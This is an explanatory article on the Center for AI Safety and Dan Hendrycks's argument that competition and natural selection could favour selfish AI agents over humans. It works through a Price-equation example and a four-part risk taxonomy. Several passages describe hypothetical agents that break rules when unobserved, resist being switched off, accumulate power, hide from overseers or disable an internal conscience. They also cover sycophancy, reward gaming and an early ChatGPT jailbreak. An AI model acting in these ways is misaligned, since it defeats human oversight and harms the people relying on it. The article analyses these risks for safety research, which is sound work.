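# The Center for AI Safety's argument that competition and natural selection could displace humans

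## The Center for AI Safety and the concepts its argument uses

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco that works on the large-scale dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 its director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, has argued that competition between companies and between armed forces acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on living things. On his account, the systems that spread will be the ones that help their owners win, many of those will be hard to control, and humans will hand over their work, then their decisions, and eventually their control over the future. Two months after Hendrycks's paper on natural selection, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not summarise his argument.

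### The organisation and its money

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Scharfenberg (2023) profiled Hendrycks, its director, for the Boston Globe in *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*. CAIS does research, advocacy and field-building, which means increasing the number of people who do AI safety research. On its *About us* page, CAIS reports 170 research papers, 300 students with technical training, and 500 machine-learning researchers at its events as the results of this work.

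CAIS also runs a compute cluster, a bank of expensive processors for training and testing AI models. About 20 research labs use it. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists past projects that include a seven-month fellowship for philosophers and a competition to detect "Trojans", which are hidden behaviours planted in a neural network.

Much of the early money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It recommended $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Another $1,433,000 went to a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists $4,025,729 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy then ended its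 support with a payment of $1,866,559, which it called an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, according to its *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023). The four grants total roughly $12.5 million.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another early source of funding. In *Hard Numbers*, a column for GZERO Media, Nover put the 2022 gift from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $6.5 million. After FTX went bankrupt, its new management asked a court for records of the payments. CAIS had refused to account for them voluntarily, according to the filing described in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023).

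CAIS continued to operate after both funders were gone. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists revenue of $10.2 million for 2024 and a budget of $7.2 million, with no single funder providing half of its funding.

US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so CAIS has a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, to do so. It dates from July 2023 and began with two employees and $718,870 in first-year revenue, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax data. Its head is Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, according to its *Action Fund Team* page. The Fund says its purpose is to advance policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to national security, and it lists American chip manufacturing among its priorities. This is somewhat at odds with Hendrycks's argument that rivalry between states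 is one of the sources of the danger, though the Fund also lists global cooperation on safe AI.

In late 2026 CAIS was still writing about the same dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *Archive* of its newsletter runs to issue 86, dated 24 November. The September issue, *AISN #81*, includes the sentence "AI companies are currently racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. In November's *AISN #85*, the editors doubted that local bans on data centres would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and suggested that regulation may have to cover the development process itself. A free online course, new in October according to *AISN #83*, covers competitive pressure as a major risk alongside malicious use and loss of control.

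### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks spent his teenage years in an evangelical family in Marshfield, Missouri. He was 27 when Scharfenberg met him, with a recent doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. He had become known in machine learning for experiments and tests. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel proposed the GELU, a function that sets how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input. It was adopted in BERT and GPT-2, two well-known language models. In 2020 he led the team behind MMLU, a test of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For years, AI companies quoted their MMLU scores whenever they launched a model. He has continued this work at CAIS, whose home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists him as a co-author of *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), on how much remote work AI can automate, and *CheatBench* (September 2026), on how AI agents game the measures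 that score them.

Hendrycks presents his argument in two texts, neither of which reports an experiment. In a footnote to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) says that the paper is "for a wide audience, unlike most of my writing", which he addresses to empirical AI researchers, and that he has simplified it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) include nearly the same note in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Both texts argue from history, biology and current examples, and use invented stories to show how the steps might connect. Hendrycks labels his own stories hypothetical, and they can't count as evidence for the argument.

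He also advises companies involved in the competition he describes. Since 2023 he has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for $1 a year, and since 2024 the data-annotation firm Scale AI for $12, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025). Much of that work involves assessing dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. He says xAI added checks and delays before its releases after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025.

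### The texts in order

- June 2022: Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika publish *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to judge whether a project raises or lowers existential risk.
- March 2023: Hendrycks publishes *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which sets out the selection argument at full length.
- 30 May 2023: CAIS releases the statement on extinction, with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
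- June 2023: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside publish *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Evolutionary pressure now takes up part of one chapter, the one on the AI race.
- 2024: Hendrycks's textbook appears, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. CAIS teaches a course to go with it.
- 5 March 2025: Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states should handle their rivalry over advanced AI.

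### The concepts

Hendrycks doesn't claim to know how engineers will build future AI systems, but he argues that we can still predict which traits will spread among them from the environment in which they compete. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. His argument relies heavily on a few general concepts, some of which have misleading everyday meanings.

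An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A program that is told to get a family to Lisbon for under €1,000, and then compares flights, pays for them and rebooks after a cancellation, is an agent, whereas a navigation app that shows three routes is a tool. Users will normally give the agent *side-constraints*, limits on how it may pursue its goal, such as "don't touch the savings account". Hendrycks's examples are "don't lie" and "don't break the law".

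*Fitness* in biology is, roughly, success in leaving offspring. AI systems have no offspring, so here the word means how widely people copy, imitate, keep using or build upon a system, compared with its rivals. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer once dominated, but its users gradually left. Microsoft retired it in 2022 and now builds its Edge browser on Chromium, the code that Google developed for Chrome. Chromium is very fit in this sense. Internet Explorer was also very fit when it dominated, but partly because it came with Windows, so fitness isn't the same as quality.

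*Natural selection* is the change in a varied population when some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. It needs only variation, retention and differences in fitness, the three Lewontin conditions. In *artificial selection*, people deliberately choose which variants carry on, as a breeder does by keeping the gentlest puppies of each litter. Human activity can also drive selection without anyone choosing the result. Mowing a lawn cuts tall dandelions before they seed but misses short ones, so over the years short dandelions take over. AI development combines deliberate and unintended selection, because companies choose their systems on purpose but may choose for profit or victory and also get traits that nobody asked for.

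*Selfish* is the term most likely to mislead. In its technical sense, it describes anything that tends to spread its own information at others' expense, with or without intent. A chain letter that promises bad luck to whoever breaks the chain is selfish in this sense. It has no intentions, but it still circulates because earlier recipients copied it, spending money on stamps and worrying about the threat. An AI system could likewise be selfish without wishes or feelings. Hendrycks does not always keep to this narrow meaning. In his abstract, he writes of agents that "pursue their own interests with little regard for humans", which sounds like a claim about motives. The technical sense is enough to describe systems that spread at our expense, but showing that such systems would also deceive their overseers or seek power requires further argument.

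A *collective action problem* is a situation in which choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. If the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind must stand to see at all, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with no better view than before. No one can fix this by sitting down alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors see an *AI race* as such a problem, in which rivals build and deploy AI faster, or with less oversight, than they would otherwise choose, "despite this being in no one's best interest". Scharfenberg quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023. A race is a collective action problem only if all the racers would be better off going slower together, and a company that expects to win and doubts the danger will not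 believe that slowing down would benefit it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish between *catastrophic* and *existential* risk. They use "catastrophic" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. The Black Death, which by their figure killed 200 million people, was catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered. They count both extinction and a permanent dystopia as existential, so humans could suffer an existential catastrophe by permanently losing control of their future, even if everyone stayed alive.

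### Extinction, racing and selection

CAIS has made three claims that need different evidence.

The May 2023 statement commits its signatories to the view that AI could cause human extinction, but does not specify how. That view would be correct if terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that caused human extinction, even if competition and natural selection played no part.

According to the claim about racing, competition makes disaster more likely because rivals cut testing and oversight to keep up with one another. Two laboratories with one AI system each would be enough for this to happen, and neither system would have to spread, vary or pass anything on.

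The claim about natural selection requires much more to be true. AI systems must form a varied population, competition must decide which of them spread, and the ones that spread must tend to be selfish in the technical sense. Humans then lose their place even if many developers build safe systems, because less scrupulous developers build systems that outcompete the safe ones. In March 2023, Hendrycks thought it likely that "the most influential AI agents will be selfish". Three months later, in the overview, he and his co-authors wrote only that natural selection "may lead to selfish traits" and that displacement could eventually follow.

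The extinction claim can also rest on a mechanism that has little to do with natural selection. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety wrote that fears of extinction "hinge largely" on recursive self-improvement, in which companies hand the development of AI over to AI systems. One company with a single line of systems could do this. So we can't infer from someone's signature on the statement what they think about natural selection, and proof that companies are cutting corners wouldn't settle whether competition favours the AI systems that are hardest to control.

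## The argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

The claim that competition favours the AI systems that are hardest to control is a deduction from evolutionary theory. Hendrycks gives it two premises: natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development", and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Each premise contains several steps, and with all of them written out the argument runs as follows:

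1. AI agents will differ from one another, new versions will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more widely than others.
2. Natural selection operates on any population of which these three things are true.
3. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong enough to outweigh people's efforts to keep AI safe.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions in nature would not extend to the way AI agents treat humans.
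5. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.
6. Selfish agents that are more capable than humans can take control from them and keep it.
7. So humans will probably lose control over their future.

Few people would dispute that AI systems vary or that some spread more than others. The argument depends much more on how strong the selection is and whether it favours selfishness. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. The premise is that natural selection *may* dominate AI development, so it follows only that AI agents may turn out selfish. In his lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks's headline claim is that advanced AIs "will be selfish", but he keeps the "may" in the premise beneath it.

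He illustrates the mechanism with a made-up story. Companies start by checking everything their AI agents produce. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so a firm whose agent has been producing advertisements from detailed briefs tells it to come up with the next campaign itself. To carry out such open-ended orders, the agent gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some firms also loosen their agents' side-constraints, replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule may hardly ever break the law, but it has one more option than an agent with the strict rule, and on the few occasions when that option is profitable, its owner gains on its competitors. Other firms then copy the agent or lose business to those that do.

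Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable. One conscientious laboratory works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that rivals have little reason to develop their own. Natural selection then has almost no variation to act on, because nearly all the agents come from one design.

### How AI systems meet the three conditions

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces short lists of conditions for natural selection back to Darwin and thinks the geneticist Richard Lewontin's is perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin's three conditions don't depend on genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to languages, legal systems and car designs as well as to AI.

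Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than one all-powerful system. An army, a company and a person who wants help with email need different things from an agent, and several agents can work in parallel. Varied groups of AI systems also tend to make more accurate predictions than a single system, and they are less likely to fail all at once, which is why farmers plant more than one variety of seed. These are good reasons to expect agents with different skills. But the argument depends on agents differing in how strict their side-constraints are, meaning the limits on what they will do to reach a goal. Many companies could adapt the same model to different jobs while its developer kept the same limits on every version.

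Retention is the easiest condition to meet. It requires only that each version resemble the one before, not that agents reproduce biologically. Developers copy agents outright, adjust old versions to make new ones, and reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. An agent can also pick up an earlier one's habits by imitating it. Retention is compatible with fast progress, since many small steps can make December's agents look nothing like January's.

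Agents will also differ in fitness, since people will adopt and copy the accurate, cheap and efficient ones more than the rest. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith. The trait itself must help cause the difference in how widely agents spread. If a loosely constrained agent spreads only because its seller has a huge sales force, its loose constraints don't meet this condition. The copying process must also not push the trait in one direction. AI developers may well do this by retraining each new version to follow rules more reliably. Natural selection can still occur then, but the retraining may cancel its effect.

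### The traits that spread

Hendrycks speculates about which traits successful AI agents will have in common, much as eyes and teeth have evolved separately in unrelated animals. The obvious one is being useful, but seeming useful also works if the user can't tell the difference. People train AI models by rewarding answers they believe are true, so where people are wrong, the training rewards a model for repeating their mistake. The result can be a model that tells its users what they want to hear.

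Being hard to switch off also raises an agent's fitness. Suppose a firm has one agent that anyone can turn off from a menu and another that runs the payroll, the orders and the phones. When the firm needs to save money, it will drop the first and keep the second, even if neither has any wish to survive. Finally, an agent that gains money, access or influence can do more for its owner, and can use its position to make sure people keep using it. Customers have some reason to avoid both kinds of agent, because people dislike products they can't get rid of, but many companies make money from selling such products.

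In the appendix, Hendrycks argues that selfishness need not involve pursuing power. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that shares it with similar agents. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder doesn't preserve itself, but it helps spread its genetic information by saving its relatives. His examples of selfish AI include one that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans, and one that helps developers build systems that are harder to interpret. Neither has to deceive anyone or seek power to count as selfish.

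The paper's main historical evidence is that AI developers have already given up transparency for performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read, and searched about 200 million moves a second. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It could beat typical human players within two hours, and the same method worked for Go, but people couldn't trace why it chose a move as they could with Deep Blue. Large language models then developed abilities their developers hadn't planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse such requests.

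Hendrycks sees a trend of programmers specifying less of how a system works. They first wrote the rules, then only the features a system should look for, and later left even those to the system. He says that researchers used to talk about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it. The history shows that developers will give up a safety property in exchange for enough performance. It is weaker evidence that they prefer systems that resist control, because opacity was a side effect of a method that worked better. Deep Blue was also easy to inspect partly because it could only play chess.

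In this account, AIs also compete with humans. When a firm gives a person's job to an AI system, the system spreads at that person's expense, so Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI. He expects AIs' advantage to become enormous. Processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, and an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. It could also copy itself at will, whereas humans need nine months and then about 20 years of upbringing to produce another adult. He points out that most people wish gorillas no harm, yet gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with ours. The speed comparison holds only "all else being equal", as he says, and a fast chip doesn't help an AI that must wait for a laboratory result or a court ruling.

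### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks says that the Price equation formally justifies the three conditions, but doesn't write the equation out. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in essentially this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

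Here $z_i$ is the value of some trait in parent $i$, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in its average value from one generation to the next. The parent's fitness, $w_i$, is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average, so the mean of all the $w_i$ is 1. The difference in the trait between the parent and its offspring is $\Delta z_i$. The covariance term, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is the effect of selection, and measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. The remaining term, $\mathrm{E}$, is the effect of transmission. It is the average change that happens in copying, with more weight for parents that leave more copies.

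As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of AI agents have loose side-constraints and 90% have strict ones, and that the loose ones spread 10% faster in each round of users renewing or replacing their agents. For every 100 agents at the start, one round turns the 10 loose agents into 11 while the strict ones remain at 90, so the loose share rises from 10% to 10.9% (11 out of 101).

The equation gives the same answer. Let $z$ be 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, so that the average of $z$ is the share of loose agents. Relative to the average, a loose agent's fitness is 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.089, and a strict agent's is about 0.990. With only two types, the covariance is the difference between these figures (0.099) multiplied by the variance of the trait (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The result is 0.0089, a gain of about 0.9 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every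 copy matches its original. The variance is greatest when the population is evenly split, so the share of loose agents grows slowly at first and fastest when it is near half.

If overseers catch and withdraw 5% of the loose agents in every round, the loose agents multiply by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and still outgrow the strict ones. The strict agents grow faster once overseers catch more than one in eleven loose agents per round, or about 9%.

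| Rounds | Loose share, none caught | Loose share, 5% caught per round | Loose share, 12% caught per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| 25 | 55% | 25% | 5% |
| 50 | 93% | 50% | 2% |

Correcting agents has a different effect from withdrawing them. If developers tighten the constraints of 5% of the loose agents in each round and keep those agents in use, the transmission term becomes negative, and the loose share settles at 45% instead of rising towards 100%. The stricter version of Lewontin's conditions rules out this bias in copying.

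All three of Lewontin's basic conditions hold in every column of the table. There are two kinds of agent, each passes on its type, and they spread at different rates. Yet loose agents take over when nobody catches them and almost disappear when overseers catch 12% of them per round. When the conditions hold, selection occurs, but they don't determine which kind of agent it favours or how quickly.

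Hendrycks goes further, writing that natural selection is assured once the conditions hold, which leaves "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". He expects the pressure to be intense if agents adapt rapidly, there are many varieties of them, and economic or international competition is fierce. Speed does matter, since fifty rounds of selection would take fifty years if users replaced their agents yearly but about seven weeks if they replaced them daily. But faster rounds would also speed up the decline of loose agents wherever overseers caught enough of them, so the intensity of selection doesn't determine whether it favours loose agents.

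Several of Hendrycks's examples of things that evolve count against the claim that selection favours selfishness. He says that legal systems tend to survive if they are fair and efficient, that scientific theories compete better if they are accurate, and that regulation can influence which car designs succeed. He doesn't claim that everything that evolves is dangerous, and notes that car designs can't act and political parties can't exist without people. AI agents differ in both respects, or may come to. This explains why selfish agents would be more dangerous than selfish car designs, but not why selection would favour selfish agents.

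Gardner similarly notes that the Price equation defines selection but doesn't predict what it will do in a particular case. Critics have compared it to a footballer who, asked how his team will win the next match, replies "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to know exactly this. The equation is useful here in the same way, because it directs attention to whether loose constraints and fitness are correlated, but only evidence about real companies and AI systems can settle that.

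Another difficulty is that the advantage may not last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Lewontin's conditions describe a single cycle of Darwin's process, and they may explain adaptation only if we also assume that the cycle repeats. The 93% in the table likewise depends on loose constraints helping by the same amount 50 times in a row. A scandal and a change in the law could end the advantage in, say, round 12.

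### Why cooperation in nature might not protect humans

Animals often help one another, so natural selection can't always favour selfishness. In biology, an altruistic act raises another organism's expected number of offspring and lowers the actor's own, whatever the actor intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* cites vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that could produce such behaviour and argues that none of them would make AI agents good to humans for long.

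One mechanism for cooperation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps a partner that may return the favour, or helps others to build a reputation. Both forms work among selfish individuals if the favour is worth having. Hendrycks accepts that AI agents about as capable as humans might reciprocate with us, but expects them to stop when they can do everything better themselves. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer. In the slides, he extends the argument to commerce. How long reciprocity lasts therefore depends on how long AI agents need people to run power stations, sign contracts and buy things. Reciprocity fails only once humans are dispensable, so it could protect them during much of the period in which they are supposed to be losing control.

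Kin selection explains altruism between relatives, who are likely to share the gene that causes it. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when such a gene will spread. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is

$$b > \frac{c}{r}$$

where $c$ is the cost to the altruist and $b$ the benefit to the recipient, both in terms of reproductive fitness. Their relatedness, $r$, is the probability that they share a gene inherited from a common ancestor. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost for a sibling and more than eight times the cost for a cousin. As relatedness falls towards zero, the benefit would have to be infinite.

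Hendrycks states the rule for kin selection backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", but the ratio must be *less* than relatedness. Taken literally, his version would make altruism easiest between unrelated individuals. His conclusion still holds under the correct rule, since humans and AI agents share no ancestor and very little information. He adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

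Altruism can evolve without kinship, but only if those who receive help are more likely than average to be altruists themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game in which organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists score 11 each, and two selfish organisms score 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish organism, the altruist scores 0 and the selfish organism scores 20. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms 12.5, so altruism dies out. Altruists average more than selfish organisms only if both types meet their own kind more than about 77% of the time. A human who receives help from an AI agent doesn't carry the agent's design, so the help doesn't by itself spread the tendency to help. The tendency could spread if the human then bought more copies of the agent, but that would be reciprocity again.

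Group selection could favour altruism if groups of cooperators did better than groups of selfish individuals. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of humans and AI agents would lose to a group of AI agents alone, unless the humans contributed something. He also warns that selection between groups makes them hostile to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which care for their own troop and attack others without mercy. The group selection objection overlaps heavily with the one about kin. Gardner explains that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance in the Price equation, so they aren't independent mechanisms that each fail.

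Hendrycks thinks that both forms of selection would make AI agents favour one another over humans. But his argument also requires AI agents to differ widely, and the more they differ, the less kinship they have. He says that an agent may do better to compete with others whose information is unlike its own, and elsewhere he fears a world of AI agents in constant conflict. Such agents might still harm humans, but it is less clear that they would cooperate to do so.

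He also leaves out network reciprocity, in which clusters of cooperators do better than the defectors around them. It is one of the five standard mechanisms of cooperation on the biologist Martin Nowak's list, which *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* reproduces. Banks that let their AI agents deal only with agents that had passed an inspection would form such a cluster. This would protect people only if the inspection tested for the right things, but it wouldn't require kinship between AI agents and humans.

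Some people hope that more intelligent AI will also be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that humans have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to people of other nations and races, and AI might continue in that direction. For Hendrycks, anyone who relies on this must be confident of three things:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
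2. The true ones are good for humans if AI applies them.
3. An AI that knows what is moral will act on it.

Philosophers dispute whether there are moral truths. Even if there are, they may not suit us. An AI convinced of utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with happier digital minds. One that followed Kant would not kill us or lie to us, but might take little interest in whether our lives went well. An AI could also know what is right and not do it, as people often do. If there were an 80% chance that moral truths exist, an 80% chance that they suit us and an 80% chance that AIs would act on them, and these were independent, the chance of all three would be 51%. This is a good argument against relying on intelligent AIs to be kind, but it gives no reason to think that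 they will be unkind, so it does little to support the claim that selfish agents will prevail.

### Fitness convergence

The argument so far doesn't require AI agents to care about spreading. Hendrycks then considers agents that can edit their own code, and therefore their own values. Some might choose to value fitness directly. An agent that also valued beauty or friendship would sometimes give up an advantage for them, and would be outcompeted by one that never did. Over time, he argues, the values of competing AI agents would converge on fitness alone. He calls this fitness convergence, and contrasts it with accounts in which a flaw in training gives an AI a dangerous goal.

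The prediction requires competition so intense that no agent can keep values that don't help it compete. Humans evolved under competition for a very long time, and they still care about beauty, pleasure and the people they love. A defender of the prediction could reply that AIs, unlike humans, might be able to rewrite their values quickly. Even then, an agent that cared about its customers could keep up with one that purely maximised its fitness, as long as customers decided which agents to keep.

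Some prominent technologists are relaxed about AI taking over from humans. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and finds this acceptable because they are part of a grander scheme. Hendrycks objects that evolution is not the same as progress. Arms races in nature produce claws, shells and toxins that take great resources to make, and they often leave species no better off than their ancestors. AI agents that evolved in the same way might suffer too. He also sees no need to hurry, even for people who hope for an intergalactic civilisation, because slower development would lose them at most a few galaxies a year, while an avoidable disaster could lose them everything.

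### The remedies and their weaknesses

Hendrycks offers no remedy that he considers reliable. He compares his proposals to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places, so together they may stop what any one of them would let through.

He starts with objectives, the measures by which developers reward an AI during training. A badly chosen objective can produce the opposite of what its designer wanted. In 1908, he writes, a dog in Paris received a steak for saving a child from the Seine, and was soon pushing children in to rescue them. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent found that it could score more points by circling the same three targets than by finishing the course, even though it kept crashing and caught fire. An AI that does exactly what we ask could also harm us, by being so helpful that we forget how to do things for ourselves.

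Hendrycks suggests that an AI could avoid fixing on a single value by simulating a "moral parliament". Each moral theory would get delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true, say 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. The delegates would bargain, and the AI would follow the result. For example, the utilitarians might agree to keep humans alive if the Kantians agreed to make the humans as happy as possible.

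He admits that all objectives are vulnerable to deception. Volkswagen built cars that reduced their emissions during tests and polluted freely on the road, and an AI could similarly learn to behave well only when it is being tested. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because aggressive people learn to restrain themselves when someone is watching. In the worked example, overseers catch 12% of the loose agents in every round. If some loose agents hide better than others, the overseers will mostly remove those that hide badly, and the share they catch will fall. Once it drops below about 9%, loose agents start to spread again.

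An artificial conscience would be a separate part of the system that blocked any immoral action an agent was considering, whether or not a person was watching. Researchers had built simple versions by 2023. Such a conscience would work only if the agent couldn't disable it, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that get around any internal constraint. Even a rule that forced an agent to report its beliefs honestly could fail, because the agent might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe, much as 94% of academics in a survey he cites placed themselves in the top half of their field.

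Inspection means looking inside a neural network to find out how it reaches its decisions, perhaps with the help of other networks that search for hidden behaviour. Hendrycks concedes that neural networks may always be too complex for people to understand.

These measures make individual agents safer, but they don't stop another company from selling an agent with fewer restrictions. Hendrycks also says that even when companies deliberately select their AI agents, they mostly choose ones that help them compete. He therefore proposes institutions that could change which agents spread.

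One safeguard Hendrycks discusses is a coalition of AI agents that restrains any member that tries to dominate the others. He calls it a Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for sovereign power, and models it on how groups of humans band together against a would-be tyrant. It would be useless if one agent became stronger than all the rest combined. The agents could also use their ability to cooperate against humans. Hendrycks would therefore keep the coalition dependent on people, perhaps by programming its members to function properly only while humans are doing well. But he expects selection to erode this dependence, because agents that could do without humans would be more efficient.

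The other is regulation. Hendrycks's model is aviation, where the US authorities approve each new design before it enters service and deaths in commercial flying fell by 95% in twenty years. He admits that aviation rules are "written in blood", meaning most of them followed crashes, while rules for AI would have to come before a disaster. Governments could also use AI dangerously themselves. As evidence that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, he cites the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although he grants that these weapons remain a serious threat.

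He ends by recommending more support for research on AI safety. He also wants people to avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, and to avoid building systems that can suffer or would deserve rights, because rights would limit our power to decide which systems spread. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures", in the hope that a common danger will bring rivals together. Only this last recommendation would remove the competition he identifies as the cause, and it requires the competing companies and governments to agree to stop.

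## Company and military races in the four-part taxonomy of catastrophic risk

Hendrycks's March 2023 paper focused on competition as a driver of natural selection among AIs. Three months later, he, Mazeika and Woodside argued that competition could also lead to catastrophe more directly, by pushing armed forces to automate and companies to neglect safety. They divided catastrophic AI risks into four categories, each with a different kind of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, the AI race a structural one, and organizational risks an accidental one. Rogue AIs, which pursue goals against our interests, have an internal cause because the problem lies in the technology itself.

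Hendrycks keeps the same four categories in his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, but describes rogue AIs more cautiously. The overview describes them as "far more intelligent than humans", while the textbook describes systems that may outperform humans in many tasks.

### The four categories

Malicious use covers terrorists who design a pathogen with an AI's help, people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents, propagandists, and governments or companies that use AI to make their power permanent. In 2022, researchers took an AI that designed medicines and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The Center for AI Safety suggests restricting access to the most dangerous models, checking who the customers are, improving biosecurity, and making developers legally liable for harm.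 It acknowledges that these aims can conflict, since keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands protects people from terrorists but makes it easier for those few to become tyrants.

The AI race category covers autonomous weapons, cyberwar, automated retaliation, unsafe products, mass unemployment and dependence on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes safety regulation, public records of training data, human oversight of important decisions, better cyberdefence, and international agreements with ways to verify and enforce them. It also suggests that governments may eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.

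Organizational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts that happen because an AI developer is careless or its systems are too complex to predict. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while tidying their code. The model they were training to be uplifting produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. The proposed remedies, mostly taken from other dangerous industries, are outside teams that look for weaknesses, a chief risk officer, auditors who report directly to the board, and security strong enough to keep out foreign spies. The Center for AI Safety also wants companies to show that a model will be safe before they train it, and to assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

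Rogue AIs might exploit a badly chosen measure of success, acquire new goals over time, seek power, or deceive the people overseeing them. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" calls these mechanisms more speculative than the other risks. In one real but far from catastrophic example, a health-care program used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. American hospitals and insurers spend less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program underestimated how much care black patients needed. The paper recommends keeping AI out of critical infrastructure and not giving it open-ended goals such as "make as much money as possible" until research has shown that people can control it. It also proposes an off-switch shared by several countries, and more research on making AIs honest and finding hidden behaviour inside them.

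### Why armed forces would hand over decisions

The military argument is mainly about speed. Modern sensors collect more information than officers can read, so an army uses AI to find the important patterns. It can then act faster than its enemy, who has to adopt AI to keep up. Combat speeds up until people can no longer follow it, and commanders have to choose between trusting the AI's decisions and acting too late. Each army's automation gives the other a reason to automate further, even if nobody wants to lose control.

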